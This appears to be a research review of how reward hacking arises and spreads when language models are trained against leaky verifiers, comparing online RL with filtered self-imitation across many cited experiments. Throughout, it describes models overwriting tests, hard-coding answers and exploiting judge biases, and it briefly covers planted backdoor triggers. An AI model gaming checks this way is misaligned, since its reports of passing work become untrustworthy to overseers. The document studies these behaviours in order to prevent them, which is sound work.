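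Hacking took hold after 80 to 100 updates, or roughly 20,000 to 26,000 outputs. That delay includes both the time to find a working exploit and the time for it to spread. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of outputs. At that rate, there is a 90% chance of at least one attempt in the first ten updates, and spreading would account for most of the delay. But 0.09% may be a single output out of 1,130 (113 test problems with ten outputs each), and some attempts don't work. The true rate of working exploits could easily be ten times lower, in which case finding one would account for a much larger part of the delay.

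The correct programs that overwrote the tests suggest how h can rise without a successful hack. Such a program earns its reward by solving the problem, but the update also reinforces the overwriting. Later, the model may overwrite the tests on a problem it can't solve and be rewarded for the overwriting alone. In one variant, the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every hack from the update. Overwriting alongside correct code still grew, and the hack rate rose slowly to 0.9%. Filtered self-imitation could spread the habit the same way, since its dataset would also include correct programs that overwrite the tests. This environment had no imitation arm, however, so we don't know how soon one round on 51,200 samples would have produced the same behaviour.

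### Which exploits take hold after the first sample

An exploit may not spread even after a model first samples it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier, in which the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. They also tested about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. All these runs used online training, mainly with DAPO.

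For each phrase, they first measured how often the untrained model wrote it, and then its conditional advantage. To compute this, they took the outputs containing the phrase, worked out the advantage each one would receive from a perfect checker, and averaged the results. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase are right more often than the model's other answers to the same problem. These four examples come from a 7-billion-parameter model:

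| Phrase the checker rewards | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Training with a correct checker brought accuracy to about 90%. Rewarded phrases associated with good work spread and left accuracy mediocre, because the model soon earned full reward whether or not its answer was right. Of the rewarded phrases associated with bad work, the common one destroyed accuracy and the rarer one faded away. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering.

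Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that the damage follows the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage. Both factors matter, but a simple product doesn't fit the results for these four phrases. The product for "reason step by" is only twice as negative as that for "let me verify", yet the model lost nearly all its accuracy with the first phrase and almost none with the second. Egashira and colleagues themselves describe two factors but give no formula.

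The three-answer model from earlier partly explains why the rarer phrase, "let me verify", disappeared. The untrained model answered correctly about 16% of the time, nearly three times as often as it wrote that phrase, so online updates would favour correct answers. But the three-answer model would also predict a slow decline for "reason step by", which instead took over, so the connections between outputs must have mattered too.

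Self-imitation would probably keep the "let me verify" exploit, which online training removed here. If outputs with the phrase are mostly wrong, they make up about a quarter of what this checker accepts at the start, and one round of perfect imitation would preserve that share. This is a derivation, because Egashira and colleagues trained no model by imitation. Even their rare phrases appeared in about 5% of outputs, which is 500 times as often as an exploit that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

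Another run in the same paper comes closer to an unreachable exploit. It started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python", the one-word exploit that had ruined the base models. Training went much as it would have with a correct checker. If that run had the standard length of 500 updates with 256 outputs each, the model produced 128,000 outputs without the exploit.

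Some exploits also take much longer to find and adopt than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge. During online training, the model learned to exploit six of them, after anywhere from 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. In another experiment they describe, the model could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts to cheat failed, and it returned to honest work before eventually cheating successfully. Failed attempts earn no reward, so online training makes them rarer, which can delay the first working exploit.

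#### A small test where neither method kept the exploit

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking in a word-guessing game. The half-billion-parameter model had first learned to play competently. The flawed scores gave credit for coloured clues, and some versions summed that credit over all turns, so a player could earn more by delaying the solution.

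Seven GRPO runs produced no lasting exploit. In the most promising one, a player who stalled could earn about 3.3 points, compared with about 2 for a fast solver. Even before training, longer games tended to score higher, so GRPO had examples to learn from. Partway through, games lengthened to an average of six turns and the score rose, as expected if the model were learning to stall. By the end, the average was back below four turns. In the next run, removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't make the exploit last.

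One round of self-imitation from the same starting model also failed to teach it to exploit the score. The model played 1,440 games and trained on the three highest-scoring of the 12 games for each word. This training lowered its average score per turn from 0.391 to 0.365 and its true performance from 0.253 to 0.172.

This is one of the few cases where both methods started from the same model and trained against the same flawed score. The comparison is weak because each configuration ran only once, the model was tiny, and the budgets did not match. It is mainly useful as a counterexample to the idea that a high-scoring exploit in the samples is bound to spread.

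### Errors that training finds at once but does not amplify

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied ordinary weak tests with no planted loophole. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of Python exercises whose original tests miss many bugs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or a much larger set of extra tests as the reward. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same.

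False passes (programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones) were common from the start. They made up 14.5% of accepted outputs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On new problems, the model trained on weak tests finished 0.2 percentage points behind the other model, and the data ruled out a gap above about 0.75 points.

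The model did find the errors, so a failure to find them doesn't explain this stability. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false pass, so GRPO reinforced only false passes in those groups. Yet false passes didn't grow as a share of accepted outputs. The model also didn't settle on one trick. The task with the most verified wrong programs had 55, all different.

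Zhang also sampled three untrained models to see where the errors came from. Online training mostly carried over mistakes the model was already making. For nine of 11 recurring kinds of wrong output, the error was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. Sixteen samples per task, drawn before training, also predicted well which tasks would later reward false passes (a rank correlation of 0.80).

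Some of these false passes were sound programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected. Zhang's audit of all 2,821 false passes in the main runs confirmed that 48% were wrong, so wrong programs made up about 7% of accepted outputs. A longer, 800-step test on two other models also found no growth, although for one of them it could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

Perfect imitation would also keep the share constant on each task, so the choice of method may matter little for errors of this kind. The contrast with LeetCode fits the toy model of Li and colleagues, since redefining run_tests() works on every problem, while a bug in one MBPP program usually earns no reward on the next task. But the two experiments also differ in model, tasks and length.

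### Output variety and rejected samples

If training makes a model's outputs more alike, the model also becomes less likely to find new exploits. The usual measure of variety is policy entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one.

Xiong and colleagues tracked entropy under GRPO and RAFT++, a version of their self-imitation loop that adds GRPO's clipping and a correction for slightly old samples. They trained two models with each method on mathematics problems, using four outputs per prompt. In both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, which learns only from accepted outputs. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. GRPO eventually overtook it and finished slightly ahead, with average accuracy of 56.3% against 56.1% for the larger model and 28.4%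 against 27.6% for the smaller one.

They attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration. As evidence, they report that when they loosened the clipping limit on probability increases for the smaller model, entropy fell less and RAFT++ improved more in the later stages.

None of these runs measured exploits. If the pattern carries over to leaky verifiers, accepted-only training would more quickly spread an exploit already in its samples, and GRPO would be more likely to find a new one late in training. But entropy measures only how concentrated the outputs are, not which outputs have disappeared, and a model that cheats the same way every time also has low entropy. Because RAFT++ refreshes its samples almost as often as GRPO does, the comparison mainly tests the effect of using rejected outputs. Imitation from one large, old batch could behave differently.

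Online training can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs, and an exploit can make the loss much worse. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model solved 86% of problems at least once in 16 tries before training, and 4% after training with the "python" exploit. Because every output containing "python" passed, a group made up of such outputs gave the model no signal to return to honest solutions.

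How a method treats failures also affects the search. GRPO and imitation learn nothing from a problem where every attempt fails, but a plain policy gradient that scores failures as −1 pushes the model away from what it just tried. Xiong and colleagues found that these all-failed problems were the most harmful to the policy gradient method, and that most of GRPO's advantage over it came from dropping them. In principle, punishing failed honest attempts could also push a model towards an untried exploit, but they did not test this.

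The LeetCode experiments tested two ways of handling outputs that the verifier accepted but a detector flagged as exploits. One method dropped the flagged outputs from the update, much as a filter for self-imitation would, and the other kept them with a penalty. With a perfect detector, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% when the outputs were dropped. Across all the detectors tested, hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged outputs and in only one that penalized them. Penalties push the model away from an exploit and from habits that accompany it, while dropping the output lets those habits grow. However, when the detector was unreliable, the method also penalized programs that didn't exploit the verifier, and the model learned slightly less about coding.

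## Keeping and reusing accepted samples

Once the verifier has accepted an exploit, the developer's handling of the data determines how often the model trains on it. Suppose a hard prompt yields five passing programs, all of them the same exploit. A cap of ten programs per prompt would keep all five. If the developer makes five passes over the dataset in each round and keeps old samples for three rounds, the model trains on the exploit 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 times. Removing duplicates would cut this to 15. Restarting from the original model in every round would instead cut it to 25, because only the last round's training remains in the final weights.

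Online training normally discards each of the five samples after at most a few gradient steps, so the model has to write the exploit again before it can train on it again. But imitation also repeats honest samples, so the effect of those 75 repetitions depends on what else is in the dataset.

### Caps and duplicates

Capping the number of accepted samples per prompt raises the hacked share of the data if exploits occur mostly on hard prompts. In the earlier example, keeping one sample per prompt raised the share from 2.4% to 6.8%. A cap lowers the share if a few prompts supply most of the exploits. Suppose one prompt yields 60 accepted programs that overwrite the tests, and ten other prompts each yield 20 programs that pass without an exploit. Exploits make up 60 of the 260 accepted programs, or 23%. After a cap of 10 per prompt, they make up 10 of 110, or 9%.

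In both cases the cap makes prompts count more equally, which moves the overall hacked share towards the average of each prompt's hacked share. A successful round of imitation has the same effect on the next batch, as in the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, so a cap makes part of that change happen earlier. In the multiplication environment of Li and colleagues, this effect alone raised the overall hacked share by 5.7 percentage points.

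Removing duplicates reduces the share of exploits if they resemble each other more than honest solutions do. If a prompt yields 30 honest programs in 25 distinct versions and 10 exploits in 2, removing duplicates lowers the exploits' share from 25% to 7%. On an easy exercise with only one natural solution, it would remove mostly honest programs. Exact matching also misses duplicate exploits that differ only in a comment, and it does little to remove varied bugs like those Zhang found.

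Removing duplicates within each prompt still leaves a copy of the exploit on every prompt where it appears, and those copies are probably the ones to worry about. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their verifier that removed the same number of errors, and found that true accuracy after online training could differ by 38 points between the two. They recommend first fixing the mistakes that the model repeats across prompts. Their advice also seems sensible for imitation data, but they didn't test it there.

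Exploits also differ in how far they spread from a single prompt. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to GRPO runs to estimate how much reinforcing an exploit on one prompt raises hacking on others. The prompt with the highest estimate was a problem about coloring a grid. The model's program for it returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. In that environment, programs that passed only the visible tests were more often ordinary wrong programs than clear hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. A cap limits the number of samples regardless of how much the model can reuse from them.

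### Passes, pools and restarts

Extra passes leave the data's hacked share unchanged but bring the model closer to reproducing it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured how quickly this can happen with a dataset made up only of exploits. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on 611 coding problems and tested the model on kinds of exploit that were not in the training data:

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate on new kinds of exploit |
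|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 76 | 35% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 228 | 61% |

Each update used four examples, so if the checkpoint numbers count updates, the first pass ended at about checkpoint 153. In that case, most of the rise came before training repeated any example. Repetition may matter more when exploits are 1% of the data, because a single pass contains few of them.

Pooling samples from earlier rounds makes the share of exploits in the training data lag behind the share in the newest samples. If round one supplies 1,000 accepted samples with 2% exploits and round two supplies 1,500 with 8%, the pool contains 140 exploits, or 5.6%. This lag helps while exploits are spreading but does harm after the developer repairs the verifier, because the old exploits stay in the pool unless the developer rescores every sample.

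When a developer restarts from the original model, as Singh and colleagues did, old exploits can reach the new model only through the data. Cleaning the dataset before restarting should therefore bring the hack rate close to the original model's. If the developer continues from the latest model instead, any habits in its weights remain even after the data is cleaned. The earlier evidence for restarts concerned over-optimization of reward models, not exploits of this kind.

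Most of these predictions remain untested:

| Choice | Predicted hacked share of the data | Predicted hack rate after imitation | Test that counted exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per prompt | Moves towards the average of the prompts' shares | Follows the share if the exploit transfers between prompts | None |
| Removing duplicates | Falls if exploits are more alike than honest solutions | Same as for caps | None |
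| More passes | No change | Moves closer to the share in the data | EleutherAI, on exploit-only data |
| Pooling rounds | Lags behind the newest round | Rises more slowly, and falls more slowly after a repair | None |
| Restarting | No direct change | Loses what earlier rounds left in the weights | None |

### Old samples in online training

Online training doesn't always discard its samples quickly. Some systems generate samples while a separate engine updates the model, so the samples are several updates old when the model trains on them. Others store samples in a replay buffer. Either practice makes online training a little more like filtered self-imitation.

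*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared the effects of reusing samples in PPO and in imitation, on a task that rewarded short answers. The imitation method trained on the best of several fresh samples. PPO did about as well with eight rounds of gradient steps on each batch as with one. Imitation did better with two rounds than with one, but heavier reuse could hurt it. The paper's explanation is that PPO corrects for the age of a sample, while imitating old samples moves the model back towards the older version that generated them.

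That correction should matter for an exploit that has become rarer since the model sampled it. PPO and GRPO weight a sample's update by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. If an accepted exploit is now a tenth as likely as when the model wrote it, replaying it gets a tenth of the weight, whereas imitation gives it full weight every time. Reuse should therefore revive a fading exploit more readily under imitation, although nobody has measured this and I am deriving it from the update rules.

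Studies of old samples in online training have measured reward and accuracy. *GAC* (2026) let the model that generates samples lag up to 32 updates behind the one being trained under GRPO, and training became less stable as the lag grew. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested lags of up to 127 updates with a different method, and accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) used a buffer of samples up to 10 model versions old and reported rewards. None counted exploits, and no published study seems to have done so while varying the age or reuse of online samples.

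A fixed dataset and a stream of new batches also differ in prompt order. Imitation usually shuffles its samples, while an online run may work through its prompts in a planned sequence. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy prompts first tended to make hacking start earlier. They suggest that this order leaves hard prompts to pile up late in training, where honest passes are rarer and compete less with exploits the model has already found. Sequences they chose with their simulator delayed onset by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary sequences.

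### Fine-tuning data with 1% exploits

Khalifa and colleagues tested how a few exploits in imitation data affect later reinforcement learning. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles in which a model can edit the tests. Occasionally, o4-mini failed to find a solution and rewrote the checking code instead. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were exploits. They fine-tuned smaller, weaker models on this set for five epochs, then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles.

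For comparison, they also trained eight models with GRPO alone. Two of these learned to hack without any priming: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which reached about 60%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The other six did not, so they show more clearly what the fine-tuning added:

| Model | GRPO alone | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No hacking | Peaked at 80–90% |
| Qwen3-8B | No hacking | Peaked at 80–90%, after a slower start |
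| Qwen3-4B | No hacking | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No hacking | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | No hacking | No sustained hacking |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No hacking | Near zero |

The same fine-tuning data led to almost complete takeover by hacking in two models and to little or no hacking in the other four. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in size, architecture and earlier training explain this, but they didn't isolate the effect of any of them.

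All the primed models began GRPO with a hack rate near zero, roughly what good imitation of a dataset with 1.2% exploits should produce. Nearly all the growth came during the online stage. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on HumanEval, where its hacked share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after GRPO. But no arm continued with imitation, so this growth doesn't show which method spreads exploits faster.

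Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the models used. When the primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it almost always removed the check from the test file, as o4-mini had. The unprimed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach and left the tests unchanged.

#### Share or number?

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. All three small models they tested hacked earlier when the share of exploits was higher. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate of about 80% with every mixture. Qwen2.5-3B's rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture and at around half with the 10% and 20% mixtures.

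Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed under 20% in the experiment with about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% in the one with 100 exploits among 2,000. Fewer exploits led to far more hacking, presumably because there were also far fewer honest solutions. This supports Khalifa and colleagues' view that the share of exploits matters more than their number in models this small, contrary to earlier work on data poisoning.

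The honest solutions may even have made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to exploit the verifier. Its exploit rate reached about 60% with GRPO alone but only 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% exploits. These figures come from separate experiments, so the gap is only weak evidence that fine-tuning on data with some exploits can lead to less exploitation than no fine-tuning.

#### A teacher's exploits and the model's own

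This was distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger teacher, and not self-imitation. The difference matters most for exploits that the smaller model never writes. A teacher can raise the frequency of such an exploit from almost zero to 1% in one step, without the long search that online training would need. In self-imitation, an exploit can make up 1% of the accepted samples only if the model already writes it about that often relative to its honest passes.

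Khalifa and colleagues also removed every exploit from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Removing every exploit required an exact check of the arithmetic, and developers rarely have an equally exact check for ordinary code.

### Why the hacked share does not fix the hack rate

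Two models fine-tuned on the same exploits can have very different hack rates when the prompt doesn't ask for exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B for 10 epochs on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then testing them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

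Both models had learned to find exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use them unasked. This difference may also affect online training. EleutherAI had earlier tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt told them to. It suspects that the two results have the same cause, though it had not yet run the same online test on GPT-OSS. Many of the apparent hacks in the Qwen3 runs were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

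What surrounds the exploits matters as well. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. On 150 new tasks that could be gamed, a judge model scored its hacking at 63.5 out of 100, against 20.9 for the original model. Epifano then changed 151 of the demonstrations in two ways:

| Training data | Hacked share | Change in hacking score |
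|---|---|---|
| All 605 demonstrations | 50% | n/a |
| 151 deleted | 43% | −0.2 |
| 151 replaced with honest answers | 37.5% | −21.0 |

Deletion achieved more than half of the reduction in the hacked share but did not reduce hacking. With three training runs per condition, the size of replacement's benefit over deletion is uncertain (95% interval, 8 to 34 points). Still, the result suggests that a developer who detects exploits in imitation data would do better to sample the same prompts again until the model finds honest solutions than just to delete the detected exploits.

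Dropping detected exploits may also change the share of exploits in the remaining data very little. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) simulates a monitor that catches a fifth of the exploits in a dataset where half of the samples are exploits. Exploits still make up 44% of the samples it doesn't flag.

Honest examples can sometimes strengthen the effect of bad ones. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), each bad example paired a trigger in the prompt with a behavior chosen by an attacker. These examples could have little or no effect alone, but the behavior appeared when clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, were added. With the dataset size fixed, the effect peaked at intermediate mixtures and nearly vanished when all the examples were bad. Clean examples may help the model connect the behavior to the trigger, which it may otherwise connect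 to the task as a whole. An editable test file might act as a trigger in the same way, but the experiments tested planted backdoors, not verifier exploits.

### More special-casing from data without any

A more surprising experiment raised the hack rate with a hacked share of zero. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few visible tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, so passing them all requires special-casing. They proceeded in three steps:

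1. They sampled programs with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. Under this prompt, 28% of the outputs did so.
2. They drew ten samples per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining special-casing. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and an honest program.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, either with the original system prompt or without it.

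Fine-tuning on the same reasoning and programs lowered the hack rate on new problems of the same type when the original prompt was included, but raised it above its starting level when the prompt was left out.

The change of prompt probably matters because the reasoning still reflected the instruction to pass the tests. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked, and this more often led to special-casing on new problems. Training on the programs alone would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible, but the researchers did not do this.

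The effect is unlikely to come from exploits that the judge model missed when it screened the data. With only 146 examples, the researchers could inspect many by hand, and they removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest or a special-cased program and no judge was needed. It is less certain how general the effect is, because the dataset was small and covered only one type of task.

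Fine-tuning on the same examples also affected models differently, raising hacking in GPT-4o but lowering it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often before fine-tuning. In every model, however, fine-tuning without the original prompt led to more hacking than fine-tuning with it.

Ordinary self-imitation uses the same prompt for sampling and training, so it would not normally cause this effect. A developer who samples with special instructions and then removes them for training could cause it by accident. Changing the prompt can also reduce misbehavior. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes sampling with prompts that discourage misbehavior, then training on those samples with prompts that permit it. This prevented models from learning to special-case code or overwrite evaluation functions, even though the training signal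 rewarded both.

Screening the reasoning as well as the program would catch some, but not all, of the exploits that an outcome filter misses. In EleutherAI's run on exploit-only data, 63% of the exploits at checkpoint 15 had no exploit-related words in the reasoning. By checkpoint 44, when the model was exploiting far more often, that share had fallen to 17%.

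## What repeated rounds do to the hacked share

With graded scores, the hacked share can rise every round because exploits outscore honest work. A pass/fail verifier gives exploits no such edge, and one perfect round of imitation leaves the hacked share on each prompt unchanged. The share across the whole dataset can still change from round to round, for four reasons:

- **Supply:** hard prompts, where exploits are common among the passes, start to yield more accepted samples.
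- **Chance:** when few samples survive the filter, the share drifts at random.
- **Transfer:** an exploit learned on one prompt appears on others.
- **Ease of learning:** on new problems, the model repeats an exploit more reliably than it finds honest solutions.

### Hard prompts that start to pass

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for an easy prompt and 100 for a hard one. The easy prompt yields 80 honest passes. The hard one yields 5 honest passes and 5 exploits, so exploits are 5 of the 90 accepted programs, or 5.6%. After a round of imitation, the easy prompt yields 95 honest passes, and the hard one yields 20 honest passes and 20 exploits. Exploits are still half of the accepted programs on the hard prompt, but they are now 20 of 135 overall, or 14.8%.

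The overall hacked share can change even if each prompt's own share stays the same, because it is an average of those shares, weighted by how many accepted samples each prompt supplies. The hard prompt supplied 11% of the accepted programs before the round and 30% after it. Hard prompts usually gain weight because they have more room to improve. A prompt that passes 80% of the time can increase its supply by at most a quarter, while one that passes 10% of the time can increase it tenfold.

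Supply alone can raise the hacked share only up to a limit. Once both prompts pass every time, they supply equal numbers of samples, so the overall share is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. The earlier example with 100 prompts reached its limit of 11.3% in a single perfect round. If exploits are concentrated on easy prompts, the same process lowers the share.

The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to individual outputs, can separate supply from the other causes if we apply it to prompts. Let q be a prompt's hacked share and ω the factor by which its weight among accepted samples changes over the round. The change in the overall share Q is

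ΔQ = Cov(ω, q) + E[ω Δq],

with averages taken over the old weights. The covariance is the effect of supply. The other term collects all changes within prompts, whether they come from chance, transfer or ease of learning. In the two-prompt example, that term is zero and supply accounts for the whole rise of 9.3 percentage points. If the easy prompt had instead yielded 90 honest passes and 5 exploits after the round, the overall share would have risen by 13 points, with 3.7 of them coming from changes within prompts. A developer needs correctness labels for each prompt to make this split, and a study that reports only the overall share can't make it.

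### Chance when few samples survive

Imitation also copies random variation in sampling. Suppose 10% of the accepted outputs use one particular exploit, and the developer keeps 20 accepted samples per round. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 contains the exploit, in which case a model that fits the dataset perfectly loses it. There is a 13% chance that four or more contain it, which at least doubles its share.

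The share stays at 10% on average, but after ten such rounds its standard deviation is 19 percentage points. With 2,000 kept samples per round, the standard deviation is only 2 points. If the rounds went on forever, the exploit would eventually either disappear or spread to every sample, and the chance of it spreading to every sample would equal its starting share of 10%. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

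Online training can amplify a chance lead. Geodesic, a research group, simulated a model that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. With exact gradients, whichever of the two starts out more common keeps extending its lead, as in the three-answer model described earlier. When the two started out equal and the updates came from small groups of samples, the action that ended up more common varied between runs. Larger groups and a lower learning rate reduced this variation.

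Under perfect imitation, by contrast, a chance lead does not tend to grow in the next round. The feedback in online reinforcement learning could help explain why only half of the runs collapsed in the mathematics experiment with the weak judge, although runs can differ for other reasons.

### Exploits that transfer or are easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on exploits from hard prompts may try the same trick on easy ones, which then supply exploits for the next round. This transfer can push the hacked share past the limit set by the initial supply of exploits, up to 100%. The size of the increase depends on how widely the trick works. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, the bugs were varied, and their share of accepted programs did not grow even during long online training.

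Ease of learning matters most when the prompts are new. Suppose 10% of the training data are exploits, and the model attempts exploits and honest solutions in those proportions on new problems. The exploit always passes, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time. The next batch then contains 10 exploits for every 54 honest passes, a hacked share of 16%. If the model imitates that batch and moves on to more new problems, the share rises again:

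| Honest attempts that pass | Starting share | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |

With new prompts, each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by its pass rate divided by the honest pass rate, because honest attempts still fail and the filter removes those failures. On prompts the model has already fitted, it no longer produces failures, so perfect imitation preserves the exploit's share on each prompt. The table holds honest skill fixed, so growth would be slower if training also made the model better at the task.

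The essay *Physics of RL* combines transfer and ease of learning in a toy model of online training. In each environment, the AI being trained can use or ignore a habit of reasoning about reward. Each approach has its own success rate, and its learnability is how fast that rate improves with use. In a single environment, the habit can prevail because it starts with a higher success rate or because it improves fast enough to catch up.

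With more environments, the habit can start out rarer and still take over, as long as it helps on average and transfers at least as well as skills specific to each task. If verifier exploits behave the same way, a varied training set should favour general tricks, such as overwriting tests, over tricks that work on only one kind of problem. This is still a hypothesis, and the essay describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, such as treating every output as either reward-seeking or not.

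### Fifteen rounds of expert iteration

One experiment followed filtered imitation for much longer than most. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in a scratchpad hidden from the grader, then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, they took 100 prompts from each of four sets of tasks, sampled five answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each. Over the whole run, the model produced 30,000 samples and trained on 6,000 of them.

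The training tasks rewarded relatively mild faults, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. In tests on four other sets of tasks, the model's exploit rate rose 2.6-fold on average. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was on a task where the model had to choose between a sound program that failed an incorrect test and a string of special cases that passed every test. The smallest, one point, was on a task where an email assistant could tell its user to ignore a message accusing it of wrongdoing.

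All the tasks were multiple-choice and scored 0 or 1, so picking the best of five was effectively a pass/fail filter that kept one sample per prompt. Such a filter raises the exploit rate quickly. If the model exploits a prompt 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five samples is an exploit.

The honest answer scored zero on every training prompt, so all accepted answers were exploits from the first round. The experiment therefore can't show exploits displacing honest solutions among accepted samples. It does show transfer, since the exploit rate rose on kinds of task the model had never trained on. After training, the model's scratchpad also more often contained reasoning about what the user believed and how a grader would score the answer. The researchers suggest that training reinforces reasoning that works across many exploitable tasks, and that this reasoning then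 carries over to new ones.

They did not test online reinforcement learning, but proposed PPO as a follow-up. The format also made exploration easy, because the model only had to pick the wrong option. A coding model would have to write a working exploit before the filter could keep it.

#### Later rounds in an early study

Singh and colleagues ran several rounds of filtered imitation in 2023 and measured performance but not exploits. On competition mathematics, most of the improvement came in the first round. On introductory coding problems, a second round lowered scores on both the main test set and HumanEval, although performance on the training problems kept rising. The team suspects the model overfitted the 2,342 coding problems it trained on.

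Programs that exploit weak tests on particular training problems could also cause a growing gap between training and test scores, and the measurements can't distinguish this from ordinary overfitting. An exploit that worked on every problem would probably have raised the test scores too, so the results show no sign of one.

One experiment compared repeated rounds with a single round on more data. Drawing three times as many solutions per problem from the original model and fine-tuning once gave 40.3% on the mathematics test, while two ordinary rounds gave 41.0% and three gave 41.9%. Sampling again from the improved model was slightly more useful than drawing the same number of samples at once. Repeated rounds could also favor exploits in this way, since the filter treats correct solutions and successful exploits alike, but the gain in test accuracy here was under two points.

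One of their preliminary trials did involve something close to an exploit. When they showed the model the correct answer and asked it to write a solution, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. An answer checker accepts such solutions.

### Predicting when hacking takes over online

The largest body of evidence on how hacking grows during online training comes from Deng and colleagues, who recorded 325 GRPO runs on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and produced more than 19 million outputs. Most of the runs had the run_tests() loophole described earlier. In another 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those.

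The two loopholes have different definitions of a hack. For the displayed tests, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails all the other tests. For the overwritten tests, the definition also covers failed attempts and correct programs with a uselessly weak test function. The onset in the overwritten-test runs therefore shows when tampering became common, rather than when exploits made up half of the accepted outputs.

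A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that rarely did. Even with the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of outputs per prompt also shifted the onset. Raising the number of outputs per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make onset come earlier. But onset is measured in steps, and a step with 64 outputs per prompt uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so hacking spreads faster per sample only if onset takes fewer than a quarter as many steps.

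#### How the simulator works

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, tracks how likely each prompt is to produce a correct program, a hack or something else. It stores these chances as two log-odds, correct against other and hack against other, and records how far training has moved each one from its starting value. If Δ is that movement, the update without its momentum term is

Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b),

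where η is the learning rate. The simulator computes A and b from the outputs in the current batch, weighted by their GRPO advantages. The term b is a direct push, so a rewarded hack on one prompt can raise the log-odds of hacking on another. A acts on movement that has already happened. If it is positive, earlier gains compound, and if it is negative, they fade.

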